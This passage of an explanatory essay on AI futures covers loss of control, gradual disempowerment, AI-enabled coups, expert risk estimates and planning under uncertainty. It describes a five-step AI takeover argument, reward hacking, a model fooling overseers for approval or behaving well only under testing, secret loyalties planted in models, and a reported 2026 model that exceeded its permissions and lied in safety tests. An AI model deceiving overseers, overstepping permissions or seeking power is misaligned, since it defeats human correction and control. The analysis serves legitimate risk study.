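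He considers several things that could still make life good. One is pleasure, which technology could make far more intense and lasting. Many people would find pleasure alone rather empty, so he adds the quality of experience, such as enjoying beauty or understanding something profound. People could also do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they try to get the ball into the hole using only clubs. Finally, some purposes come from culture and relationships. A machine can't keep your promise to a friend for you, because what matters is that you keep it yourself.

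Amodei's answer relies mainly on activities and relationships. He enjoys swimming and video games, though they produce nothing of economic value, and he doesn't mind that others are much better at them. He says most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and that doesn't seem to bother them.

Restrepo describes a loss that this doesn't fully address. If half of all workers stopped today, the economy would collapse, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed". That is different from being outperformed. An average nurse knows that there are better nurses, but her patients still need her. Friends and families would still miss each other however capable the machines became, so relationships seem the best of these answers. Relationships offer least to people who have few close ties and are needed mainly at work.

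## How people could lose control

The good outcomes that Amodei and Bostrom describe assume that people still decide what the machines do. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or correct the AI systems that shape their future. AI systems could take power for themselves. Governments and firms could gradually stop needing people, who might then lose their power over the economy. Or a small group could use AI to take power from everyone else, in which case only that group would still have control.

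### AI takeover

"P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something about as bad. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, review the case for expecting a takeover, much of which comes from Bostrom's earlier work. The argument has five steps:

1. Developers build AI systems that are better than people at planning, research, persuasion and hacking, and that can work alone for long periods.
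2. Training leaves some of these systems with goals their developers didn't intend, and tests don't reveal it.
3. Those goals are so open-ended that gaining power would help the systems achieve them. *(Weakest step)*
4. The systems gain control of enough money, computers and machinery that people can't stop them.
5. They keep control, because they can copy themselves onto any available computer and improve faster than people can.

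Developers can easily give AI unintended goals because they can reward only what they can measure. If a company rewards an AI agent for closing customer complaints, the agent may learn to close them without solving the customers' problems. A model that scores well whenever its overseers approve of its work may end up aiming for approval, and once it can fool them, it can get approval for bad work. Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily fix this, since a very capable system could in principle have almost any goal. Researchers call the task of giving AI the right goals *alignment*.

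The third step relies on an idea called instrumental convergence. Suppose an AI system's only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. It would prove more with more computers, and it couldn't prove any if someone switched it off, so it has a reason to acquire computers and to stop people from switching it off. This is true even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone.

The main objection to this argument is that it works only for goals without a natural stopping point. A coding agent that cheats to pass a test has achieved its goal once it passes, so controlling a power station would not help it. Developers can also find faults in one model and correct them before they build the next.

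Growiec and Prettner answer the second point by arguing that trial and error fails in the case that matters most, because nobody could correct the mistake after a successful takeover. On the first point, companies have good commercial reasons to build agents that pursue broad aims for months, and one badly trained system might be enough to cause a takeover. People may also hand over much of the power themselves, so AI might not need military force to gain control. For example, a firm whose managers approve every decision could lose to a competitor that lets AI decide.

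The handover makes the fourth step much more plausible but does little to support the third. A system with modest goals could run most of the economy and still accept correction. Whether training tends to produce open-ended goals is an empirical question that the general argument can't settle.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could lose control even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well mainly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could remove these needs one at a time:

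1. Firms replace people with AI, because those that refuse lose business to competitors.
2. Most income goes to the owners of machines, or to AI-run businesses, so firms have less reason to produce what ordinary people need.
3. Governments get their taxes from AI profits instead of wages, and use AI in place of officials, police and soldiers.
4. Governments and firms serve people less and less, and people fail to stop this while they still have votes, property and the ability to strike. *(Weakest step)*
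5. People's influence becomes too small for them to win it back.

The best historical evidence comes from how governments acted when they needed their people. Kulveit and colleagues note that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They contrast this with "rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil. These governments depend less on their citizens' taxes and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

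Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil in the North Sea, and it still is. That is a hopeful precedent for countries whose institutions are strong before AI replaces most workers. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to do most of the country's work and serve in its army, so the example covers only part of what AI might change.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that people would fight back. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include the feedback that would make it worse but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. They describe society drifting towards catastrophe without serious opposition, which would be unusual for a change this large. He thinks fear of advanced AI could cause major social conflict before the technology arrives. Governments may also step in.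 The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey held in May and June, gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance too, but think it could fail because fixing one problem can worsen another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a basic income. People can afford food again, but they now rely on a government that no longer needs them. If the government instead limits the use of AI, its economy and army may fall behind those of other countries. AI could also supply much of the news, entertainment and companionship that shape opinions, which would make it harder for people to organise.

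The objection is strong for the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still refuse orders. It gets weaker later, because the automation people would want to resist also makes their strikes and refusals less effective. A lot therefore depends on whether people notice the problem while they can still resist, which rising incomes could make harder.

### Seizure of power by a small group

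In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to take over the government. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Even a ruthless leader needs many people to follow orders, and their ability to refuse has long limited leaders' power.

AI could remove this limit, according to *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. A seizure of power might happen like this:

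1. A head of government, a general or the head of an AI company controls AI that can do the work of thousands of officials, hackers and soldiers.
2. The AI obeys this person even when the orders are illegal, because its developers built it to do so or because someone hid a secret loyalty in it.
3. The AI replaces enough of the people who could refuse before courts, legislatures or rivals can act. *(Weakest step)*
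4. The group takes control of the government.
5. AI surveillance and AI-run security forces stop any opposition from organising.

A coup that relies on AI could be hard to carry out because it needs physical force and armies change slowly. Robots are still much worse than people at most physical work, and soldiers would probably notice if their replacements answered to one person. Several companies and governments also have advanced AI, so the plotters would face opponents with similar tools.

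A group doesn't have to replace a whole army if it can disable communications, or if AI already runs the drones and planning systems the army relies on. Many government agencies may also buy the same few models, so a hidden loyalty in one model could affect every agency that uses it. Competition with other countries gives governments a reason to automate their forces despite the risks. Kulveit and colleagues also point out that leaders may like officials who never object on grounds of conscience.

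These replies are more convincing when applied to someone already in office than to the head of a company. A president could replace reluctant officials one department at a time, and each step might look like an ordinary efficiency measure, whereas a company would have to confront a functioning state.

In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This could happen without a coup or for reasons other than AI, so the figure isn't an estimate of how likely an AI-enabled coup is.

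A successful coup might also make an AI takeover more likely. A LessWrong commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other people to keep it under control. If the AI had goals of its own, it might not hand over the power.

### Which losses would be permanent

Human extinction is the only outcome that is certain to be permanent. Growiec and Prettner expect an AI takeover to be irreversible too, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. Their view is plausible if the AI systems act to stay in power.

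People can reverse gradual disempowerment for as long as governments and firms still need them. There may be no clear moment when that need ends, so it is dangerous to wait for proof.

Dictatorships have usually ended because the ruler died, supporters turned on each other, the army changed sides or another country intervened. AI security forces could rule out a mutiny and make plots much easier to detect. They wouldn't by themselves stop a ruler from ageing or a foreign power from intervening. A dictatorship in one country is therefore more likely to end than one that controls the whole world.

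### Why a booming economy could hide the problem

An economy can grow quickly while people lose control of it, because output depends on machines and resources, whoever directs them. If output grows 20 percent a year and people's share of it shrinks by a tenth each year, the amount people receive still grows 8 percent a year, even as a growing share goes to AI-run businesses that reinvest it for their own purposes.

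| | Total output | People's share | People's total income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| After 10 years | 6.2 | 35% | 2.2 |
| After 20 years | 38 | 12% | 4.7 |

People's incomes grow 8 percent a year, so they probably think things are going very well. Kulveit and colleagues call it *relative disempowerment* when people get richer but have less and less say in what the economy does.

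It could turn into *absolute disempowerment*, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. If land and energy prices rose in line with total output, people in this example could afford only 12 percent as much of them after 20 years, despite being almost five times richer on paper. Cheap entertainment wouldn't make up for unaffordable food. High growth therefore doesn't show that people are still in charge, and by the time it stopped benefiting them, they might have little power left to change course.

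### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. One group of researchers estimated the chance of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second group estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome.

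The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on existential risks in 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts in several rounds, with incentives for accuracy and persuasive arguments. Growiec and Prettner cite the superforecasters' figure for extinction caused by AI, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives the experts' much higher figure. In its 2026 survey, the institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years.

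In September 2026, after a colleague resigned over similar worries, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Builds Model to Predict Economy in 2030* quotes his admission that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also judged the risk from current models to be low.

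| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | Inability to control AI causes the same | None | Median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| Experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | About 3% |
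| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | Median 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Above 10% |

### Why the estimates differ so much

The forecasts differ partly because they answer different questions. Permanent disempowerment could happen without any deaths, so forecasts about mass deaths or extinction leave out many of the futures that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A forecast also depends on its deadline. A constant risk of 10 percent a decade would add up to about 54 percent by 2100. But Hubinger need not expect the risk to stay constant, because most of the danger could come in the years when superintelligence first appears.

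Some of the figures are also conditional forecasts. The 10 percent figure in the 2026 survey applies only if AI progress is rapid. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a halt, cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that someone had built AI that outperforms humans at every task.

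The wording of a question can change the answers in ways that make no sense. The median probability researchers gave for a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI was twice the median for any catastrophe caused by AI. The first can't be more likely, because the second includes it. Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the gap suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled number in mind.

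Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard event on the subject nearly the same question. Their mean answer before the event began was 50.5 percent, three times the researchers' mean. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than average. Even among researchers, the middle 90 percent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 percent. A minority of very high answers pulls the researchers' mean (16 percent) far above their median (5 percent), so a headline can truthfully report either figure.

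Experts may disagree partly because some know the arguments better than others. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many highly skilled machine learning experts have had little exposure to the main ideas in AI safety, and that those least familiar with these ideas worry least. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn them.

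Famous people disagree even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from less than 0.01 percent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It lists 10 to 20 percent for the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), published a month later, lists 50 percent.

Discussion hasn't resolved the disagreement about AI risk. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it, who spent about two months examining each other's reasons. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent.

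Asking AI systems doesn't help much either. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the researchers' question. The median answer was 10 percent, and the answers varied much less than people's. But the models learned from what people have written, including earlier surveys, so this is hardly independent evidence.

Unlike the forecasts that Todd scored, these estimates have no track record, because nobody can check how often catastrophes given a 5 percent chance have happened. They show that serious concern is common among people who know the technology, but they don't establish whether the true risk is nearer 1 percent or 20 percent. This uncertainty isn't necessarily a reason to delay action, since Growiec and Prettner calculate that even a low risk of extinction would justify substantial spending to reduce it.

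### What AI models did in 2026

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped the plan in September. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). The model was supposed to handle more complex tasks with less human help. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two tests, one of whether it stayed within its permissions and one of how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that it tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

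The tests support the claim that training can produce behaviour developers don't want, and they show that a more capable model isn't always better behaved. They are much weaker evidence that models have open-ended goals. A model may exceed its permissions just to finish a job, and lie about it because honest reports earned lower scores in training. It could do both without planning to gain power, which is consistent with Hubinger's view that current models pose little risk while future ones could be very dangerous.

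Encouragingly, OpenAI also caught the problem before release. But tests can miss faults, and a model that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. Delaying the release also depended on OpenAI being willing to wait while its competitors kept releasing products.

The other two dangers were less evident. Korinek and colleagues roughly estimate that people used AI for only 1.4 percent of the work in the American economy in mid-2026. Governments still depended on human workers, officials and soldiers. To detect gradual disempowerment, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major company decisions that AI makes.

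### Small and large changes, good and bad outcomes

Even a small change could do serious harm. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62 percent chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Societies have recovered from many disasters of that size, but some of the bad outcomes of a large change would leave nobody able to recover.

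| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Small change** (about as important as the internet, or less) | Growth stays near its recent rate. AI improves medicine and office work, and most displaced workers find new jobs. | Growth is much the same, but young people struggle to find work, fraud increases and AI failures kill people. Voters and governments can still correct mistakes. |
| **Large change** (at least as important as the industrial revolution) | Disease and poverty fall sharply, and most people share the gains. They can still replace their leaders and correct or switch off AI systems. | AI systems or a small group hold power, or institutions no longer need people. Output may be very high. The loss may be permanent, and at worst everyone dies. |

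## Choosing a plan when the size of the change is unknown

People have to make plans before anyone knows whether AI will bring a small change or a large one, and experts' estimates are too far apart to settle the question. People can still compare plans by working out how well each would do in either case. But there is more than one sensible way to compare them, so people who agree on all the facts can choose different plans.

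### Expected value and regret

Suppose a planner can do nothing, prepare fully now, or prepare in stages, starting with steps that use few resources and adding more if the evidence points to a large change. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything the planner cares about, not just money.

| Plan | Payoff if the change is small | Payoff if the change is large |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 10 | −40 |
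| Staged preparation | 7 | 5 |
| Full preparation | 2 | 20 |

The expected value of a plan is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. If *p* is the probability of a large change, the expected values are:

- No preparation: 10 × (1 − *p*) − 40 × *p* = 10 − 50*p*
- Staged preparation: 7 × (1 − *p*) + 5 × *p* = 7 − 2*p*
- Full preparation: 2 × (1 − *p*) + 20 × *p* = 2 + 18*p*

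No preparation and staged preparation are equally good when 10 − 50*p* = 7 − 2*p*, or *p* = 6.25 percent. Staged and full preparation are equally good at 25 percent. So a planner who wants the highest expected value should do nothing if *p* is below 6.25 percent, prepare in stages if *p* is between 6.25 and 25 percent, and prepare fully if *p* is above 25 percent.

This helps because nobody knows *p* precisely. Two people who put it at 8 and 24 percent should still choose the same plan. But the range doesn't cover all expert opinion. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study gave rapid AI progress a 14 percent chance, which would point to staged preparation if rapid progress always meant a large change. But the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 35 percent chance that AI will be at level 9 or 10 of the Technological Richter Scale in 2040, which would point to full preparation.

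Another rule doesn't use probabilities. A plan's regret in a given outcome is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff any available plan would have in that outcome. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

| Plan | Regret if small | Regret if large | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Staged preparation | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Full preparation | 8 | 0 | 8 |

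Under this rule, the planner prepares fully no matter how unlikely a large change is. If the probability is 1 percent, full preparation has an expected value of about 2, compared with 9.5 for doing nothing.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) discuss this rule and its faults in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*. The statistician L. J. Savage described it as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities and know that some plan would keep their largest loss acceptably small. The rule can be far too sensitive to unlikely disasters, and when a group uses it, members can manipulate the result by lying about their views.

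The choice can also depend on options nobody takes. For example, a reckless plan might pay 20 if the change is small and −60 if it is large. Its largest regret is 80, so nobody who follows the rule would choose it. But adding it raises the best payoff under small change to 20, which raises the largest regret of full preparation from 8 to 18. The largest regret of staged preparation stays at 15, so the planner now prepares in stages. Even without the reckless plan, the planner would prepare in stages if regret were measured as a share of the best possible payoff, because the largest regret would then be 75 percent for staged preparation and 80 percent for full preparation.

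Two people who agree about AI can still disagree about how much to prepare, if one maximises expected value and the other minimises regret. People can also want the same preparations for different reasons. One may think a large change is likely, while the other thinks it unlikely but would hate to be caught unprepared. New evidence about AI could change the first person's mind but not the second's. Expected value is the better rule for anyone who has even a rough probability, because minimising regret ignores it. Using expected value also makes planners state the probability, so other people can challenge it.

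The philosopher Toby Ord agrees. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), he called minimising regret instead of maximising impact a common mistake in thinking about AI. He was thinking of people who avoid long projects because they would feel like a "chump" if AI made years of work obsolete. Even then, the project could still have been the right choice given what they knew.

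### Robust plans and signposts

Sometimes even a rough probability is hard to defend. Lempert and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND used the term *deep uncertainty* for cases where people don't know, or can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the outcomes are, or how to value them. All three apply to AI. Economists disagree about whether capable AI would speed up growth, forecasters disagree about when it will arrive, and people disagree about how much wealth would make up for a loss of work.

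For such cases, Lempert and colleagues recommend a robust plan, which does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures. If the planner in the example wants a payoff of at least 5 whatever happens, only staged preparation qualifies. Choosing the threshold is a value judgment. If the planner raises it to 6, no plan qualifies, so the planner has to invent a better one.

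Their method for finding such plans relies on computers:

1. List the possible actions, the uncertain factors that nobody controls, and several ways of measuring success.
2. Generate hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining one plan with one guess about how the world works.
3. Search for the scenarios in which the most promising plan has a large regret.
4. Change the plan to deal with those failures, and search again.
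5. Describe the futures in which the final plan still fails, so that people know what they are betting on.

Lempert and colleagues tried this on economic growth and the environment in the 21st century. No fixed policy did well in every future. The best plan they found set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted policy every year to reach them, but relaxed the effort if costs rose too high. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, call the limit on costs a "safety valve". This plan did well under four different ways of valuing the results. The exercise used a simple model and was not meant as policy advice, but it shows why robust plans usually change over time. If planners can adjust a plan as they learn which future is unfolding, it doesn't have to suit every future from the start.

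Planners can use signposts, which are observable measures chosen in advance, to tell which outcome is unfolding. A good signpost tests an assumption that the plan depends on, early enough for the planner to respond. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Planners who assumed that artificial general intelligence would arrive late would have to reconsider if AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if AI systems had substantially automated more than half of AI research.

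The payoff example can show what a signpost is worth. Suppose it gives warning of 80 percent of large changes, early enough to raise the payoff of staged preparation from 5 to 15. It also gives a false alarm in 10 percent of small changes, and each false alarm lowers the payoff by 4. The payoff of staged preparation then averages 13 if the change is large and 6.6 if it is small. Staged preparation has the highest expected value when the chance of a large change is between about 6 and 40 percent, compared with 6.25 to 25 percent without the signpost. If the warning always came too late, the signpost would not raise the payoff for large changes, and false alarms would still lower it for small ones.

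Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic when AI passes a signpost. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that were expected to stay hard for years, and no single milestone led to a dramatic change in policy. The right threshold is hard to choose beforehand, and people argue about what it means once AI has crossed it. But a promise to reconsider is easy to break, and Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive so they can put off hard choices. A sensible compromise is to fix the date of a review and the question it must answer, but leave the answer open. Governments may need more automatic responses to some dangers.

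### Broad timelines

The plans above depend on the size of the change, but the time available to prepare also matters. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), Ord argues that the usual debate between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, and that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates for transformative AI. Well-informed experts disagree, so anyone with a narrow range has to assume most others are wrong. Many of these experts also have very wide ranges.

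| Forecaster | What arrives | Median | 80 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, and that doubles the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 3 to 100 years away |

Kokotajlo, who led the writing of *AI 2027*, is known for expecting AI to arrive early. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance that it would arrive by then. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms: 28 percent for the current term, 35 percent for the next, 13 percent for the one after and 24 percent for later. Someone who planned only for the most likely term would probably be wrong, since the forecast gives a 65 percent chance that AI arrives in a different one.

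Announcing a single year is also risky, because once it passes, most people feel free to complain that the forecast was wrong. Ord expects this to happen to *AI 2027*.

The forecasts of Kokotajlo's group have since changed quickly. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI itself caused around 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 percent chance of that by November. They now expect that, unless someone deliberately slows development, 2027 will bring AI that a company would choose over its whole human research staff.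 Their estimates of the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

Other people revised their views too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain. METR's estimate was a useful but imprecise signpost, because METR wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. It also came after progress had sped up.

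The new forecasts make it more urgent to plan for early arrival, but they don't justify ignoring later dates. Even the most confident member of Kokotajlo's group sees about a one-in-three chance that AI won't automate all white-collar work before 2028. Ord's median was still 2038 when he spoke to Wiblin in July, but that was before METR's estimate.

### Hedging against early arrival while keeping slow projects

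Ord compares the problem to that of a town near a volcano. Some experts think the volcano could erupt within a year, and others think it will take ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it couldn't finish building walls against the lava within a year. But if it only plans an evacuation and the volcano doesn't erupt for a decade, it will have wasted the time it had to build the walls.

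The evacuation plan is a hedge, an action that helps most in the outcomes where one would otherwise do worst. Early arrival of transformative AI deserves extra attention because people would be least prepared for it. Ord thinks governments and universities do far too little to hedge against it. He suspects some people who already work on AI safety have gone too far, from hedging against early arrival to betting on it.

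A slow project can be worth starting even if transformative AI might arrive before it pays off. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including writing and publication. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so the risk of being too late lowers the book's expected value by only about 20 percent. The same reasoning applies to building an organisation or starting a field of research.

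The argument depends heavily on the forecast. If a slow project is worthless when AI arrives before it is finished, it has to be 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one to make up for a 20 percent chance of being too late. It has to be twice as valuable if the chance is 50 percent, and five times if it is 80 percent. Even on Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, a five-year project was more likely than not to finish too late. Some slow projects are ten or a hundred times as valuable as the alternative, so they can still be worth choosing, but ordinary ones often won't be.

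AI safety work is also probably more neglected now than it will be later, which is another reason to do some of it immediately. Ord guesses that, after allowing for this, an option that would take five to ten years to produce results remains someone's best about half the time. Society needs someone preparing for each plausible arrival date of transformative AI, but people can specialise, so one person doesn't have to prepare for all of them.

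Plans for later dates also need to depend less on today's circumstances. By 2035, the leading AI companies may be different, China may make its own advanced chips, and unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people not to give up their principles to please whoever runs governments and AI companies now.

### Planning only for outcomes where one's action matters

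Some people say one should plan only for the outcomes where one's action makes a difference. A planner can indeed safely leave out an outcome in which every plan leads to the same result, because it raises or lowers all the expected values equally and so can't affect the choice.

The advice goes wrong when people also leave out outcomes where their action matters less, because small differences in likely outcomes can affect expected value more than a large difference in an unlikely one. In the payoff example, the best and worst plans differ by 60 points if the change is large and by only 8 if it is small. Someone who plans only for the large change will prepare fully. But if the large change has a probability of 10 percent, full preparation has an expected value of 3.8, lower than staged preparation (6.8) or doing nothing (5).

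People can also make this mistake several times. Suppose someone assumes that AI will arrive late, that rival countries will cooperate, and that companies will follow the rules, in each case because they think nothing can help otherwise. If each assumption has a 50 percent chance of being true and they are independent, there is only a one in eight chance that all three are true, as the plan requires. The planner may then forget that these were assumptions and start to treat them as likely.

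It is also hard to tell whether action matters more if AI arrives early or late. A common argument is that work on AI has more effect if AI arrives soon, because few people are working on the problem and the danger of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares how much difference one could make in each case, but leaves aside how likely each is, which a planner also has to consider. A later date gives people more time to raise money, train researchers and understand the problem. If a takeover is avoided, the world might also do better with a later date. Forethought estimates that the future would in that case be 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI automated its own research by 2035 than if it did so by 2027, mainly because a few people would be less likely to seize power.

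A researcher who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore have to lower it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks experienced researchers may well manage that, because they can start immediately. Donors may not, because it is hard to spend a lot of money well in a hurry. Work on other problems, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, probably matters most if AI takes more than ten years to arrive. These figures are mostly judgments from a rough research note, but they show that the best date to plan for depends on who is planning and what they can do.

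### Do tiny chances of vast stakes decide everything?

Anyone who maximises expected value seems open to manipulation by absurd promises. Suppose someone claims that an action has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion lives. If those odds are accepted, the action saves a thousand lives in expectation, more than a person could save in almost any other way. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Critics worry that the same reasoning would make a tiny chance of an AI catastrophe outweigh every ordinary concern.

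But most of the probabilities in the debate about AI are not tiny. The median AI researcher in the largest survey gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and people insure their houses against much less likely events. Ord points out that even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to roughly 80 million expected deaths. A person can take risks of this size seriously without accepting arguments that rest on a one-in-a-billion chance.

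Larger stakes also don't justify every precaution. Suppose the payoff of −40 in the example becomes −4,000. Doing nothing is then the best choice only if the chance of a large change is below about 1 in 1,300. But the planner should still prefer staged to full preparation up to a 25 percent chance, as before, because staged preparation already avoids the disaster. The value of each extra measure depends on how much it changes the result. If staged preparation had a 1 percent chance of failing to prevent the disaster, full preparation would become the better choice once the chance of a large change reached about 8 percent.

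This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Even without good evidence that a measure works, its supporters can always say that it might slightly reduce the chance of catastrophe. Sarma and colleagues warn that this argument can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions. It also makes it easy to overlook losses, such as useful research that never happens. An opponent could just as easily say that the measure might slightly increase the danger. High stakes are therefore a good reason to look for evidence that a measure helps, but they can't replace that evidence. A planner can also check whether a decision would change if the least likely outcomes were left out, and be suspicious if it would.

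### Planning for an unrecognisable future

The other objection is that if AI changes the world beyond recognition, nobody can know what would be useful in it. Past attempts to describe the distant future support this. In 1893, the American Press Association asked 74 well-known commentators to predict life in the 1990s. One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmissions, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Lempert and colleagues point out that nobody in 1893 could have known which of them to believe.

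A planner can test a plan against all 74 predictions instead of trying to pick the right one, and fix the weaknesses that appear under several of them. In their environmental study, Lempert and colleagues asked a group of experts to invent surprises that broke with current trends, then tested the plan against those too. The real future may still match none of the scenarios, but the plan can work if that future is similar enough to them.

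Much of the preparation also happens while the world is still familiar. People can judge today whether a safety test catches deceptive AI, or whether a company could switch off a system it no longer trusted, without knowing what life will be like in 2060. Lempert and colleagues define long-term planning as choosing near-term actions that shape the options of later generations, who will know more and can make their own decisions.

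The objection is much harder to answer for plans that depend on what happens after a very large change. Money saved for that time could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, and laws written for it may not suit the problems people have then. It is better to spend little on such plans and keep them easy to change.

Leaving decisions to later generations also assumes that those generations will be able to make them. After an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship, people might see what had gone wrong but be unable to correct it. So a planner can wait for signposts before making most decisions, but has to act to prevent permanent losses while the evidence is incomplete.

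## Saving, work and family decisions

In January 2026 Elon Musk told people not to worry about saving for retirement because AI would create such abundance that "it won't matter" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). Some people who fear AI have stopped saving for the opposite reason. In *AI Experts No Longer Saving for Retirement*, Tangermann quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute: "I just don’t expect the world to be around." A household that plans for only one kind of outcome, as both men do, could end up old and poor if it is wrong, so it needs a way to weigh several outcomes.

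### How much to save

Savings have value only if their owner is alive and can spend them on something they would otherwise go without. Suppose someone expects one of four futures to have arrived by the time they retire.

| Future | Chance | Do savings matter? |
|---|---|---|
| AI changes little, and people retire much as they do now | 50% | Yes |
| Wages collapse, but people keep their property | 20% | Yes, more than usual |
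| Everyone has plenty without working | 20% | Hardly |
| Everyone dies, or money and property become worthless | 10% | No |

The chance that savings matter, *w*, is therefore 70 percent.

This person earns 100 now and will earn nothing later. To keep the example simple, savings earn no interest, and the benefit of spending is its natural logarithm, so doubling one's spending is worth the same to a poor person as to a rich one. The best amount to save, *s*, is the one that makes this sum as large as possible:

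ln(100 − *s*) + *w* × ln(*s*)

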